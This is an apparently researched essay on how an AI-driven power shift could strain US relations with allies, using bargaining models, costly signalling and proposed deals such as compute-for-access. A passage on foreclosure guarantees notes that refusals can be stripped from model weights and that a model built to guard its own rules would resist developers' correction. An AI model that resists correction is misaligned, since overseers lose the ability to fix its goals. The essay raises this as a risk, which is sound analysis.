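Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expectations about future power directly. They built a statistical model of future power to estimate each state's expected chance of winning a later war. In pairs of states, they found that the higher one state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely the other was to start a war against it.

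This finding concerns wars that other states start against rising states, as the commitment problem implies, not wars that rising states might start out of ambition. It is still a correlation. States with a promising future may also differ from others in ways that make attack more likely, and a statistical forecast only approximates what a particular cabinet believed.

Leaders' concern for the future, which Tingley could set at 0.3 or 0.7, is even harder to observe in real governments. Researchers have used substitutes such as the time until the next election, but Tingley doubts that these isolate concern for the future. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), which extends an earlier study of major-power pairs between 1816 and 1992, takes an indirect approach using interest rates. Expensive borrowing should discourage war by making it costlier to fund, yet the paper finds that higher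 interest on government debt makes war more likely, as its model of preventive war predicts. This supports one implication of a model that contains a commitment problem, but it does not measure the effect of a power shift itself. The model also implies that unlikely but extreme shifts are the most dangerous, a claim the paper's historical evidence does not test.

There may be too few past cases to learn from when a shift starts in the economy. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If AI produced one, statistical patterns drawn mostly from slower changes might be a poor guide to how governments would react.

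### Bargains that leave no conflict to count

Even a perfect measure of expectations would leave a selection problem, because states that foresee a dangerous shift in power can act to prevent it. Chadefaux gives the examples of demilitarised zones and abandoned armament programmes. When a state drops a weapons programme to reassure its neighbour, neither the shift in power nor a war occurs, so the pair appears uneventful in a dataset.

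Suppose 100 pairs of states expect a large shift in power. In 90 of them, the rising state limits its own growth and the shift never happens. The other ten cannot agree on such limits, and five of them go to war. A researcher who looks only at pairs that still expected a large shift will find five wars in ten pairs, a rate of 50%, even though the rate among all 100 pairs was 5%.

Selection can also make the theory look weaker than it is. Suppose a rising state keeps growing but agrees to a front-loaded deal, making large concessions in advance. The theory predicts peace if those concessions are large enough, but the dataset would show a large shift in power without a war, which looks like evidence against the theory. Forecasting future power does not fully solve the problem, because the forecasts are based on historical data in which some states had already bargained away their growth.

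In a laboratory, the experimenter imposes the shift in power and counts every pair of players, including those that settle. But neither experiment lets the rising player give up future strength in exchange for peace, so neither tests Chadefaux's solution. Abbink and colleagues suggest studying a game in which current gains add to future strength. They expect more fighting in that game, because a low offer would both be unfair to the declining player and speed up its decline.

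### How far the evidence reaches allies

None of these studies concerns allies or AI, so applying them to either is an inference, and a weak one for the statistical work. Bell and Johnson count wars between states, so their data would not include a quarrel between Washington and Ottawa over access to AI models, or a quiet settlement such as a licence or a long supply contract. Their finding makes it more plausible that governments act on expected losses of power, but it cannot show whether an ally would react by building its own system, forming a coalition or doing nothing.

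The experiments are easier to apply to allies because their results don't depend on hostility or fear of attack, only on a player having a costly way to leave the bargain while still strong. The main doubts are that the players were students deciding alone, with anonymous partners, and that the stakes were small, about 10 dollars in total in Nanjing and 17 to 24 dollars in Tingley's sessions. A minister has colleagues, voters and a long history with the other side. Tingley leaves open whether political leaders would behave as students do, though he sees no clear reason why a longer future would have the opposite effect on them.

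The rules also differ from an ally's situation in two ways. Whoever wins a fight keeps everything that remains, so the rules build in a lasting lock-in, which a national AI model might not provide. The declining player also always starts as the stronger side, with a 70 or 80% chance of winning, whereas most allies start as the weaker side. Running the Nanjing game with a declining player who starts at 20% would test whether such a party accepts a small payment and stays, or leaves because it considers the terms unfair.

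## How large, fast and lasting a power shift could AI bring?

The students in Nanjing knew their chance of winning would fall from 80% to 30%, and when. An ally of an AI leader has to guess how much worse it would fare if bargaining broke down, how soon its position would weaken, and whether it could recover. A small loss that lasts for decades can do more to prevent a deal than a large one that ends within a year, and neither side can compensate for a loss it doesn't foresee.

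### From better AI to more leverage

Better AI gives the leader more bargaining power over an ally only if it changes what one of them would have without a deal. Suppose the leader would have an income of 100 on its own and the ally 20, and cooperation adds 10, which they split equally. The ally ends up with 25. If AI doubles the leader's own income and cooperation still adds 10, the ally still gets 25. Suppose instead that the leader's own income stays at 100, but the ally has rebuilt its hospitals and ministries around the leader's systems, so a break would leave it with only 14. Total income under cooperation is still 130, so the ally gets 14 plus half of the remaining 16, or 22. The leader gains 3 at the ally's expense without becoming more productive.

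Control of access is the most direct channel from AI to bargaining power. The strength of a threat to withhold a model depends on how much the ally would lose by switching to the next best one. For much everyday work that loss seems small. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief Raffi Krikorian says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar difference in its own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On tasks that both models always solved, the American model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it, and nobody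 can take a copy back.

Faster growth mostly makes the leader richer. It adds leverage indirectly, if the leader spends the money on its armed forces or if the ally's exporters come to depend on its market. A richer leader would also be hurt less if an ally stopped buying from it. Patell and Guest make a similar point about penalties for broken promises, noting that sums which look very large today might seem trivial after massive AI-driven growth. Growth can also spread to other states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that if AI spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leading developer.

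Cyber and military capability affects allies mainly by making protection more valuable. A government that can use the strongest closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, has some months to repair its software before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. An ally without access would lose that time. In an October 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The leader can therefore gain leverage over an ally without threatening to attack it. It can also gain leverage through conventional defence if common adversaries arm themselves with AI.

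AI that speeds up AI research could widen the leader's advantage in access, wealth and arms all at once and make it harder to close, though at first it gives the leader nothing extra to withhold.

### How long a lead lasts now

An ally that lost access to the leader's models could switch to open ones, so the lag between open and closed models indicates how far a cut-off would set it back. Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines many benchmark scores. AISI focuses on cyber skills, using short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks.

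| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Epoch AI, models since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
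| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the table differ, so the table as a whole can't be read as a trend. AISI did find that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing on its own cyber tests. On its short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models four months older. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. But AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

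A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind it in cyber work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reports, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. For ordinary work, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. An ally's civil servants could probably switch to such models more easily than its cyber defenders could.

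Developers of open models stay close to the leaders with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers make up part of the difference by copying ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Followers also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it. Even a follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model.

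A lag of a few months is therefore not guaranteed, and an ally has little control over it. The strongest open models in these tests are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing them. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta, an American company, has gone back and forth. The ally's outside option therefore depends partly on decisions by companies in Beijing and Hangzhou.

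### Could automated research make the lead grow?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Global research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Each year, developers increase the computation in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Once AI labour rivals human labour in research, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's pace.

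This is an argument that progress will get faster, which does not by itself mean a longer lead. Suppose the speed of research depends only on how good one's own AI already is, and in the same way for the leader and a follower. The follower then reaches each level of capability a fixed number of months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. But as progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger gap in capability. If capability doubles every six months, a follower six months behind has half of the leader's. If it comes to double every month, the same follower has one sixty-fourth. The lag in the table could therefore stay at six months while the frontier premium became enormous.

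The lag would lengthen if the two no longer followed the same rule. Companies with more chips can run more copies of their best AI as researchers, and Epoch AI thinks that this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 it judged the gains so far to be noticeable at most, but expected that to change within a few years. Companies could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave followers with less to learn from. If Washington restricted access to put pressure on allies, it might thus also weaken the open models that those allies would fall back on. (That last step is an inference, and it assumes that open developers depend heavily on distillation.)

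Several things would slow the leader too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress in mathematics and computer science, but much less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Delays at those stages would give the leader's followers time to catch up.

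Diplomacy would not speed up along with research. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. Two years of treaty negotiations between allies would span twenty years' worth of technical change at that pace.

### Would a large lead become decisive?

The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are among those who think it possible. They fear that very advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability has to jump so fast that other states can neither keep up nor intervene before the jump is complete, and the resulting AI has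 to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They accept these conditions only for the sake of argument, to show that a race would be disastrous if both held.

According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon, who devised the $100 game, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, who concludes that the only state with powerful AI would probably still not gain a decisive advantage, because it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. That would be hard, because even if a defence stopped 99 warheads out of 100, the remaining one could destroy a city.

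The sceptics have the stronger case on present evidence, because their opponents' case depends on several unproven technologies all working almost perfectly at the same time. But both sides are arguing about systems nobody has built, and Rendall and colleagues think the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict.

Nuclear weapons help a country much less in a dispute with an ally than in one with a rival. They deter an invasion, but Britain and France could hardly threaten to use theirs over an export licence. The AI leader might therefore gain great leverage over its allies even if every rival's deterrent remained intact. If the leader gained a decisive advantage over its rivals, its allies would lose another source of influence, because it would no longer need their help against a common enemy. Both points extend a debate about rivals to allies, and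 depend on the assumption that the leader values allies largely for that help.

### How well can the parties see the shift coming?

Unlike the parties in the two-period model, the leader and its ally know neither the size nor the date of the shift. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capability are imprecise, so governments are likely to judge the balance of power differently. The leader's companies may also have unreleased models. An ally that underestimates the shift will ask for too little while it still has something to bargain with, and one that overestimates it may pay for an inferior national system it doesn't need. Independent testing, such as AISI's, can reduce this uncertainty.

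Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. Rendall and colleagues reported in 2026 that many people expect AI to match competent humans at most cognitive tasks within ten years, and that a few say it already does. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in February 2025 the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was mid-2030. These forecasts differ partly because they define advanced AI differently.

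The dates matter to an ally because later losses weigh less in its calculation. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a loss of 100 in 2030 counts as about 66 in 2026, while the same loss in 2047 counts as about 11. The experts also disagree about what would happen after AI outperforms people at most tasks. More than half of those surveyed in 2023 gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point.

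### Three settings for the model

Extending the earlier example to 20 years shows how much duration matters. Suppose the leader and the ally divide 100 each year, and the ally's present strength gives it 30. If the ally broke with the leader now, it could keep 30 a year but would lose 40 once, for a total of 560. If it stays, each year it gets what its strength that year would secure, plus anything the leader hands over in advance. The leader can add at most 70 in the first year, and no promise about later years is binding. Neither side discounts the future.

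| Power shift | Ally's yearly share if it stays | Total | Extra needed in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | 30, but 27 in year 2 | 597 | None |
| Large but temporary | 30, but 10 in years 2 to 6 | 500 | 60 |
| Large and permanent | 30 in year 1, then 10 | 220 | 340 |

The small shift causes no commitment problem. The temporary shift requires a front-loaded deal, which the leader is barely able to offer. When the same yearly loss is permanent, no possible first-year payment is enough to keep the ally. An ally that could lock in only 10 a year would still stay, because breaking away would be worth just 160.

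Routine office work currently looks closest to the small, reversible shift, since substitutes for the leader's models are cheap and only a few months behind. Cyber defence is harder to classify, because an attacker needs the ally's systems to be exposed for only a short time. The shift could be large but temporary if the leader's companies withheld their best models for some years while followers built up their own computing power. A permanent shift would require automated research to keep favouring whoever has the most chips, and espionage, open releases and Chinese chipmaking would all have to fail to close the gap.

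## Can a rising leader make its promises credible?

When the loss of power is large and permanent, the ally needs an extra 340 in the first year and the leader can add only 70. A binding promise would solve this. If the ally could count on 28 a year for all 20 years, it would collect 560, as much as it could get by breaking away. But from the second year on, the ally would be strong enough to secure only 10 a year. The leader could then cut the payment from 28 to 10 and gain 18 a year for 19 years, or 342 in all, so the ally needs some reason to believe that the leader won't do this.

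Patell and Guest look for such reasons in a harder case, in which the United States has gained a decisive strategic advantage and its adversaries fear for their survival. Applying their argument to allies is an inference that assumes allies, like adversaries, judge a promise partly by what the leader would gain from breaking it.

### Why a promise can wear out

Penalties set today deter less as the stakes grow, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. Suppose the leader would lose a fixed 400 by breaking its promise, more than the 342 it would gain. If AI then multiplies everything else at stake by ten, the gain rises to 3,420 and the penalty no longer deters the leader. A penalty that grew with the leader's economy would avoid this, but a much stronger leader might refuse to pay it. Good conduct today is also weak evidence about later conduct, because other states can still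 punish the United States for bad conduct today.

In a survey experiment reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked American citizens about a hypothetical confrontation with China, varying China's power and past behaviour. Respondents found a more powerful China's threats more believable but its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable. The respondents were judging a rival, and Canadians might be more trusting of Washington. Still, the growth that makes a leader's threats more believable probably makes its promises to friends less so.

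Libya's experience illustrates the type shift problem, in which the people in charge or their aims change. In 2003 the Libyan leader Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal, and then dismantled his nuclear programme. In 2011, under a different president, the United States joined a military intervention against him. Cebul and colleagues say this arguably breached the earlier assurances. Patell and Guest add that officials have never experienced anything close to a decisive advantage, so even a long record in office would reveal little about how they would use one.

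### Paying to be believed

A leader can back its words with a *costly signal*, an action whose cost either reveals something about its intentions or changes what it will want to do later. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader ties its hands if it arranges to be penalized for breaking its word, and it sinks costs if it spends money upfront. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified two more by considering when the leader bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does afterwards. The last column of the table gives Patell and Guest's conclusions about a leader that secretly intends to exploit its power.

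| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | What an exploitative leader would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Make the pledge, and keep it only if the penalty exceeds the gain from exploitation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a gesture of goodwill | Pay, then exploit |
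| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base in an ally's territory | Pay, then exploit |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit | Pay, and keep the promise only if the deposit exceeds the gain from exploitation |

An exploitative leader would imitate all four signals, and a small model in the paper's appendix shows why. A leader is either restrained or exploitative, and the other side can't tell which. After seeing the leader's signal, the other side either breaks off relations or stays. If it breaks off, each side loses 20 in this example. If it stays, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An exploitative leader gains 50 from exploitation, a restrained one gains nothing, and the other side loses 100 in either case. If the other side stays and the leader doesn't exploit its advantage, both score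 zero.

Suppose the leader makes a pledge with a penalty of 30 for breaking it. An exploitative leader makes the pledge, waits, breaks it and ends up 20 ahead. If the penalty is 60, exploitation would leave it 10 worse off, so it keeps its word. It makes the pledge in either case, because refusing would provoke a break with the other side and leave it 20 worse off. The pledge therefore does not reveal the leader's intentions to the other side, but the larger penalty still works because it makes exploitation unprofitable for both kinds of leader. In general, a pledge works in this model only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation.

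In one special case, an exploitative leader would expose itself by refusing to pledge. Suppose it counts leaving its advantage unused as a loss of 30, perhaps because a rival might catch up. With a penalty of 80 for breaking the pledge, the leader loses 30 if it pledges, whether it then exploits its ally or holds back. It would rather refuse and accept a rupture with its ally, a loss of only 20. Some governments facing a rival may think this way, but it's hard to imagine one that would prefer an immediate rupture with Japan to leaving Japan unexploited.

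Sunk costs work less well because the money is gone whatever the leader does next. An exploitative leader would spend up to 70 on a gesture of goodwill, since it expects to gain 50 later and to avoid a break that would lose it 20. A restrained leader expects only to avoid the break, so it would spend at most 20. Any gesture expensive enough to deter the exploitative leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. Sunk costs can be informative when a state threatens war, because a state that is willing to fight may spend more to be believed, but when a state promises restraint, it has more to gain from being believed if it intends to break its word.

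The same arithmetic applies to installment costs. Quek gives the example of American nuclear weapons in Europe, and roughly estimates that one base there costs $260 million a year to maintain. But if the United States could stop paying whenever it liked, its promise to keep paying would also need something to back it.

A reducible cost has to meet the same condition as a pledge, so the deposit must be at least 50 in this example. A public pledge works only if voters or foreign governments are angry enough to punish the leader for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. The leader would lose a deposit held in escrow by a third party even if nobody was angry about the broken promise. But no government is likely to deposit a sum as large as the gain from a decisive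 advantage.

A pledge that would otherwise have worked can fail if a restrained leader might turn exploitative before its advantage arrives, which is the type shift problem. In the example, the other side loses 20 by breaking off now and 100 if it stays and the leader exploits it, so it stays only if the chance of such a shift is no more than 20%. The problem arises only when the penalty for breaking the pledge is too small to deter the new leadership, though Patell and Guest present it as a general weakness of pledges. A penalty of 60 would restrain a successor who valued exploitation at 50 but not one who valued it at 90, so a promise meant to outlast an election needs a penalty large enough to deter the most exploitative government that might plausibly win.

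People don't respond to these signals quite as the model predicts. Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average answer was 3.11 when a reducible cost was zero, 4.04 when it was low and 4.95 when it was high. For the other three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. This seems to favour deposits, but the wording evidently mattered a good deal too, because scores for the costless versions ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 when they should all have been equal. At high cost, a tied-hands threat also scored 4.91, practically the same as a reducible one. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with promises of restraint.

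Officials may also disagree about the same signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved they thought a state was. The size of the effect varied more with members' general outlook on foreign policy than with their military or political experience. A cabinet in Tokyo or Ottawa might therefore accept an American assurance that its successor would dismiss.

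### Giving up the ability to exploit

If no feasible penalty is large enough to deter exploitation, the leader could try to make exploitation impossible. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them even when their operator asks. A military version would be a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked.

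The other side would have to verify both that the AI systems it can see behave as described and that there are no others. The second claim is harder to check and might require foreign inspectors to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Close inspection could also leak the methods behind the best systems. One inspection would not be enough, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply remove its trained refusals. Even honest, verified limits on AI might not be enough, because a system built for ordinary science could produce an invention that the leader later turns into a weapon.

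Guarantees about AI systems also face a *succession problem*. AI systems increasingly help build the next generation, so a guarantee about one model offers little assurance if that model can help create another without it. A possible remedy is to make each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and it could be dangerous. A system that protected its own rules would resist developers' attempts to correct its goals when something goes wrong. The same technique could also make a mistaken or malicious rule permanent.

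Foreclosure guarantees work better for promises of restraint than for promises of assured access. The leader could in principle build a system that refuses to help attack Canada. It can't similarly give up its ability to stop serving Canadians, because a model on American servers is available only while somebody keeps running it. The exception is when the ally holds its own copy of the model's parameters. But this creates another form of the succession problem, because owning the copy gives the ally no claim on the next model.

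### Laws, officials and published rules

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several more modest measures, none of which they think would be enough alone. One is to give Congress more control over the use of force. Presidents have repeatedly ordered limited strikes without asking Congress first. If the law required consultation, a president who launched a surprise attack would have to defy Congress as well as break a promise. Members introduced bills to reform these powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none became law.

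The wording of such a law matters. The 2014 bill covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. The rules on covert action have similar gaps, and a president can sometimes keep most members of the congressional intelligence committees uninformed indefinitely.

War powers matter little to an ally that mainly fears Washington will refuse an export licence. A comparable law for allies might require notice, or a vote in Congress, before the government cut off their users. It would also be hard to draft, because a guarantee of "access" might not prevent slower service or a weaker model. A later Congress could repeal the law, but repeal is slow and public, so the ally would have some warning, which users abroad did not get in June 2026.

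A treaty could do something similar. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) distinguishes institutions that bind their members from those that only signal what members intend. By the reasoning above, the effort of negotiating an AI treaty would be a sunk cost, so it would do little to reassure an ally. How much the leader would lose by leaving the treaty matters more.

A president could also help make American promises credible by appointing people who have defended other countries' sovereignty throughout their careers. But foreign governments may not know those records, and appointees leave or change their minds. Regular diplomacy partly addresses this by giving those governments fresh evidence about the people now in charge. Allies probably have an advantage because their officials already work with American ones all the time.

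The government could also regulate how AI systems behave through *model specifications*, documents in which a developer sets out what a system should and should not do. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for national sovereignty into them and requiring a public process for any change. The government could also keep a record of every system from which it had removed the sovereignty rule, and limit who could use those systems. Training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and a determined government could change the text, but somebody would have to make the change, and others might notice and object. Such a rule could stop a model from helping officials coerce an ally, but it would not stop those officials from switching off the ally's access.

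### Promises to allies

Reassuring an ally differs from reassuring an adversary. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes reassurance as convincing partners of steady support and potential adversaries that they need not act out of insecurity. An adversary mainly wants the United States to leave it alone. An ally wants that too, but it also wants the United States to keep selling to it, updating what it has bought and defending it. The United States can therefore let an ally down in more ways, many of them hard to prove. A missed delivery or late release might be a broken promise, or it might only be due to a shortage of chips.

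On the other hand, the leader has much less to gain from exploiting an ally than from dominating a rival, so a smaller penalty may be enough. The promise may not have to last as long either. In the earlier example of a large but temporary shift, the ally needed an extra 60 in total, which the leader could provide by paying it 22 instead of 10 in each of the five weak years. The most the leader could gain by breaking that promise is 60, compared with 342 when the loss is permanent. Still, any five-year period includes at least one American presidential election.

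A damaged reputation might impose a penalty of that size. Suppose the leader has ten allies and earns 9 a year from its dealings with each. Squeezing one of them brings in another 18 a year, but if that scares three others into leaving, the leader loses 27 a year. American voters may also care more about a broken promise to Britain than about one to China, although none of these works tests that.

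American AI companies lose sales when Washington cuts off an ally, and they can lobby Congress in ways a foreign ministry can't. But their interests only partly match the ally's. A company wants to keep the ally as a customer but would also like to charge it more, so its lobbying protects the ally's access better than the price it pays. If computing power is scarce and American buyers will take all of it, the company may not lobby very hard for foreign buyers.

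The weakness in this argument for optimism is that allies are poorly placed to punish the leader. Reputation restrains the leader only if the allies who are watching are strong enough to leave. If the same advance in AI has weakened all ten, the leader can squeeze them all and collect 180 a year. A nuclear-armed adversary that falls behind in AI can still threaten terrible harm, but an ally's threat to buy less or withhold supplies loses force.

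An ally may not get a binding offer. Patell and Guest assume that the other side would rather fight than be exploited, which is reasonable for a state that fears for its survival. But an ally might lose more by breaking with the leader than by being exploited, say 50 rather than 40. It would then stay whatever the leader did, so the leader would have no need to bind itself.

The leader may still want something from the ally, such as a decision to run the ally's hospitals and ministries on American systems. Until the ally agrees, it can ask for a law, a deposit or a penalty clause in return. Afterwards, breaking with the leader would hurt the ally more, and the leader would have less reason to offer these guarantees.

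## Which deals can a declining ally accept now?

An ally that has not yet moved its hospitals and ministries onto American AI systems still has some say over the form of a deal. The form matters because a promise of future payments is worth only what the leader will choose to pay once it is stronger. The US government and American companies could offer the same total value as a yearly service, a stock of chips or a block of shares, but an ally should not treat the three as equal.

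### Four tests for a deal

Suppose the leader offers an ally 100 over five years in return for land and electricity for data centres. If it agrees to pay 20 a year, the ally will be so weak from the second year on that the leader could cut the payment to 5 without fear of retaliation. The ally would then collect only 20 + 4 × 5 = 40. The leader could instead pay 80 in the first year and 5 in each of the other four. The total is still 100, but the later payments are already at the level the leader would cut them to. If the ally could secure 60 by going its own way, it should accept the front-loaded offer and refuse the equal payments, unless it has good reason to trust the leader.

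Paying early can also suit an honest leader. If the ally sees an even chance that the leader will keep its word, equal payments are worth 70 to it on average. The ally would be just as satisfied with 50 in the first year and 5 a year after that, which also totals 70. A leader that intended to pay the full 100 would therefore save 30. The ally might take the money and stop cooperating, but the power shift makes that less likely, because the ally will soon need the leader more than the leader needs the ally.

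Equal payments can also work if the ally keeps some means of hurting the leader. By cutting the payment from 20 to 5, the leader saves 15 a year. Suppose the ally would respond by withholding electricity worth 20 a year to the leader. If the ally always notices the cut, the leader ends up 5 worse off and has no reason to cheat. If the ally notices only half the time, the leader's expected loss is 10, so cheating pays. It also pays if the leader has found other suppliers and would lose only 8. In general, the leader keeps paying *x* rather than the lower amount *m* as long as

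*x* − *m* ≤ *qW*,

where *q* is the chance that the ally notices a breach and *W* is what the leader would then lose.

An ally can therefore apply four tests to any offer: whether the ally gains before power shifts, whether the leader will still gain from complying afterwards, whether a breach would be visible, and whether the ally could withhold something in response. These tests are an inference from the bargaining models. A deal does not have to pass all of them. If the ally receives everything at the start, the leader's later conduct hardly matters. An ally with no better alternative may also sensibly sign a deal that fails every test, as long as its budget doesn't depend on receiving everything promised.

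It is harder for the leader to compensate an ally early with AI capability than with money. Anton Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that a country can't stockpile AI capability. The leader would have to provide something durable, such as cash, chips, trained staff or a copy of a model.

### Promises of access

The simplest offer is a promise of assured access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop in June 2026, suggests that the United States could offer this in exchange for commitments on safety and security. But the memo warns that many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, US assurances matter less than mutual leverage.

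The tests support that warning. Access arrives month by month, so the ally gets little of it early. Withholding safety commitments is also poor leverage, because an ally that stopped protecting American models from theft would give Washington a good reason to cut it off. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* also warns that a leader may exploit the dependence of a country it supplies to coerce it.

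Better terms would help with some breaches more than others. Leicht proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with the main developers, covering what the state receives and the terms on which the country's firms can buy. He distinguishes three risks. A supplier may raise prices or deliver weaker versions, so buyers need to be able to switch to a competitor. It may also throttle supply to use its computing power for something else, which is hard to prove because a supplier can always claim a shortage. Buying from data centres in several countries reduces the damage. The last risk is a complete cut-off, which everyone would notice but no contract can rule out.

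A *parity clause* would make throttling easier to detect. It would entitle the ally's customers to the same models as American customers, at the same price and speed and on the same date. The ally could check this by buying the service in both countries. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that agreements also specify when either side may suspend them, which would make it harder to excuse a breach as a misunderstanding.

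Parity does not protect an ally when Washington withholds a model from everyone. Leicht does not count the restriction on Anthropic's Fable model as a violation of parity, since American customers had no access either. But an ally that had built a hospital system on the model would still have lost access to it.

### Data centres in return for access

Leicht's preferred way to secure parity is a trade he calls compute-for-access, which he explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An ally helps American developers, who need more computing power to serve their customers, build data centres on its soil. In return, the developers guarantee its market the same commercial access as the American one. He thinks developers would be interested if a country could get about a gigawatt running within one to two years. They might also like to spread out their sites so that they depend less on American politics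 and on towns that don't want a data centre.

Hosting AI infrastructure would give an ally something to withhold. It would also give companies with contracts and billions of dollars of equipment there a reason to ask Washington for an exemption when it restricts access. Forethought, a research organisation, favours the same trade partly because sites abroad would strengthen the companies' position against the US government. Grimm similarly suggests in *Building liberal compute* that restrictions may become harder to impose once several companies have infrastructure in Europe.

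Leicht calls the scheme somewhat hypothetical. Stargate Norway, which began as an OpenAI project and is now a Microsoft one, contained only the beginnings of it. He thinks the United Arab Emirates could ask for little more than permission to import the chips. By contrast, Chatham House says the Emirates used capital, energy and location to win substantial concessions, including access to advanced models.

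Leicht would rather allies sign with companies than with Washington, because a government can reopen a technology deal over something unrelated. In December 2025, he says, the United States brought food standards into its technology talks with Britain. But a company cannot overrule a licence requirement. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objects that developers would be powerless if the government ordered them to withdraw the computing power, most likely during a crisis when an ally needed it. Leicht replies that the trade mainly insures against a commercial gap, in which American firms have a model and allied firms don't. For models that only selected organisations or governments may use, he expects shared security standards and a country's ties to China to matter more than its data centres.

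The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that such deals would make Europe more dependent. On her account, Europe would offer permits, cheap energy and tax breaks for the data centres and then tie its factories to American models as well. She asks who would control the combined system and who would keep the profits. She says Europe would only move its dependence "from the cloud into the factory", and that it should build its own systems instead.

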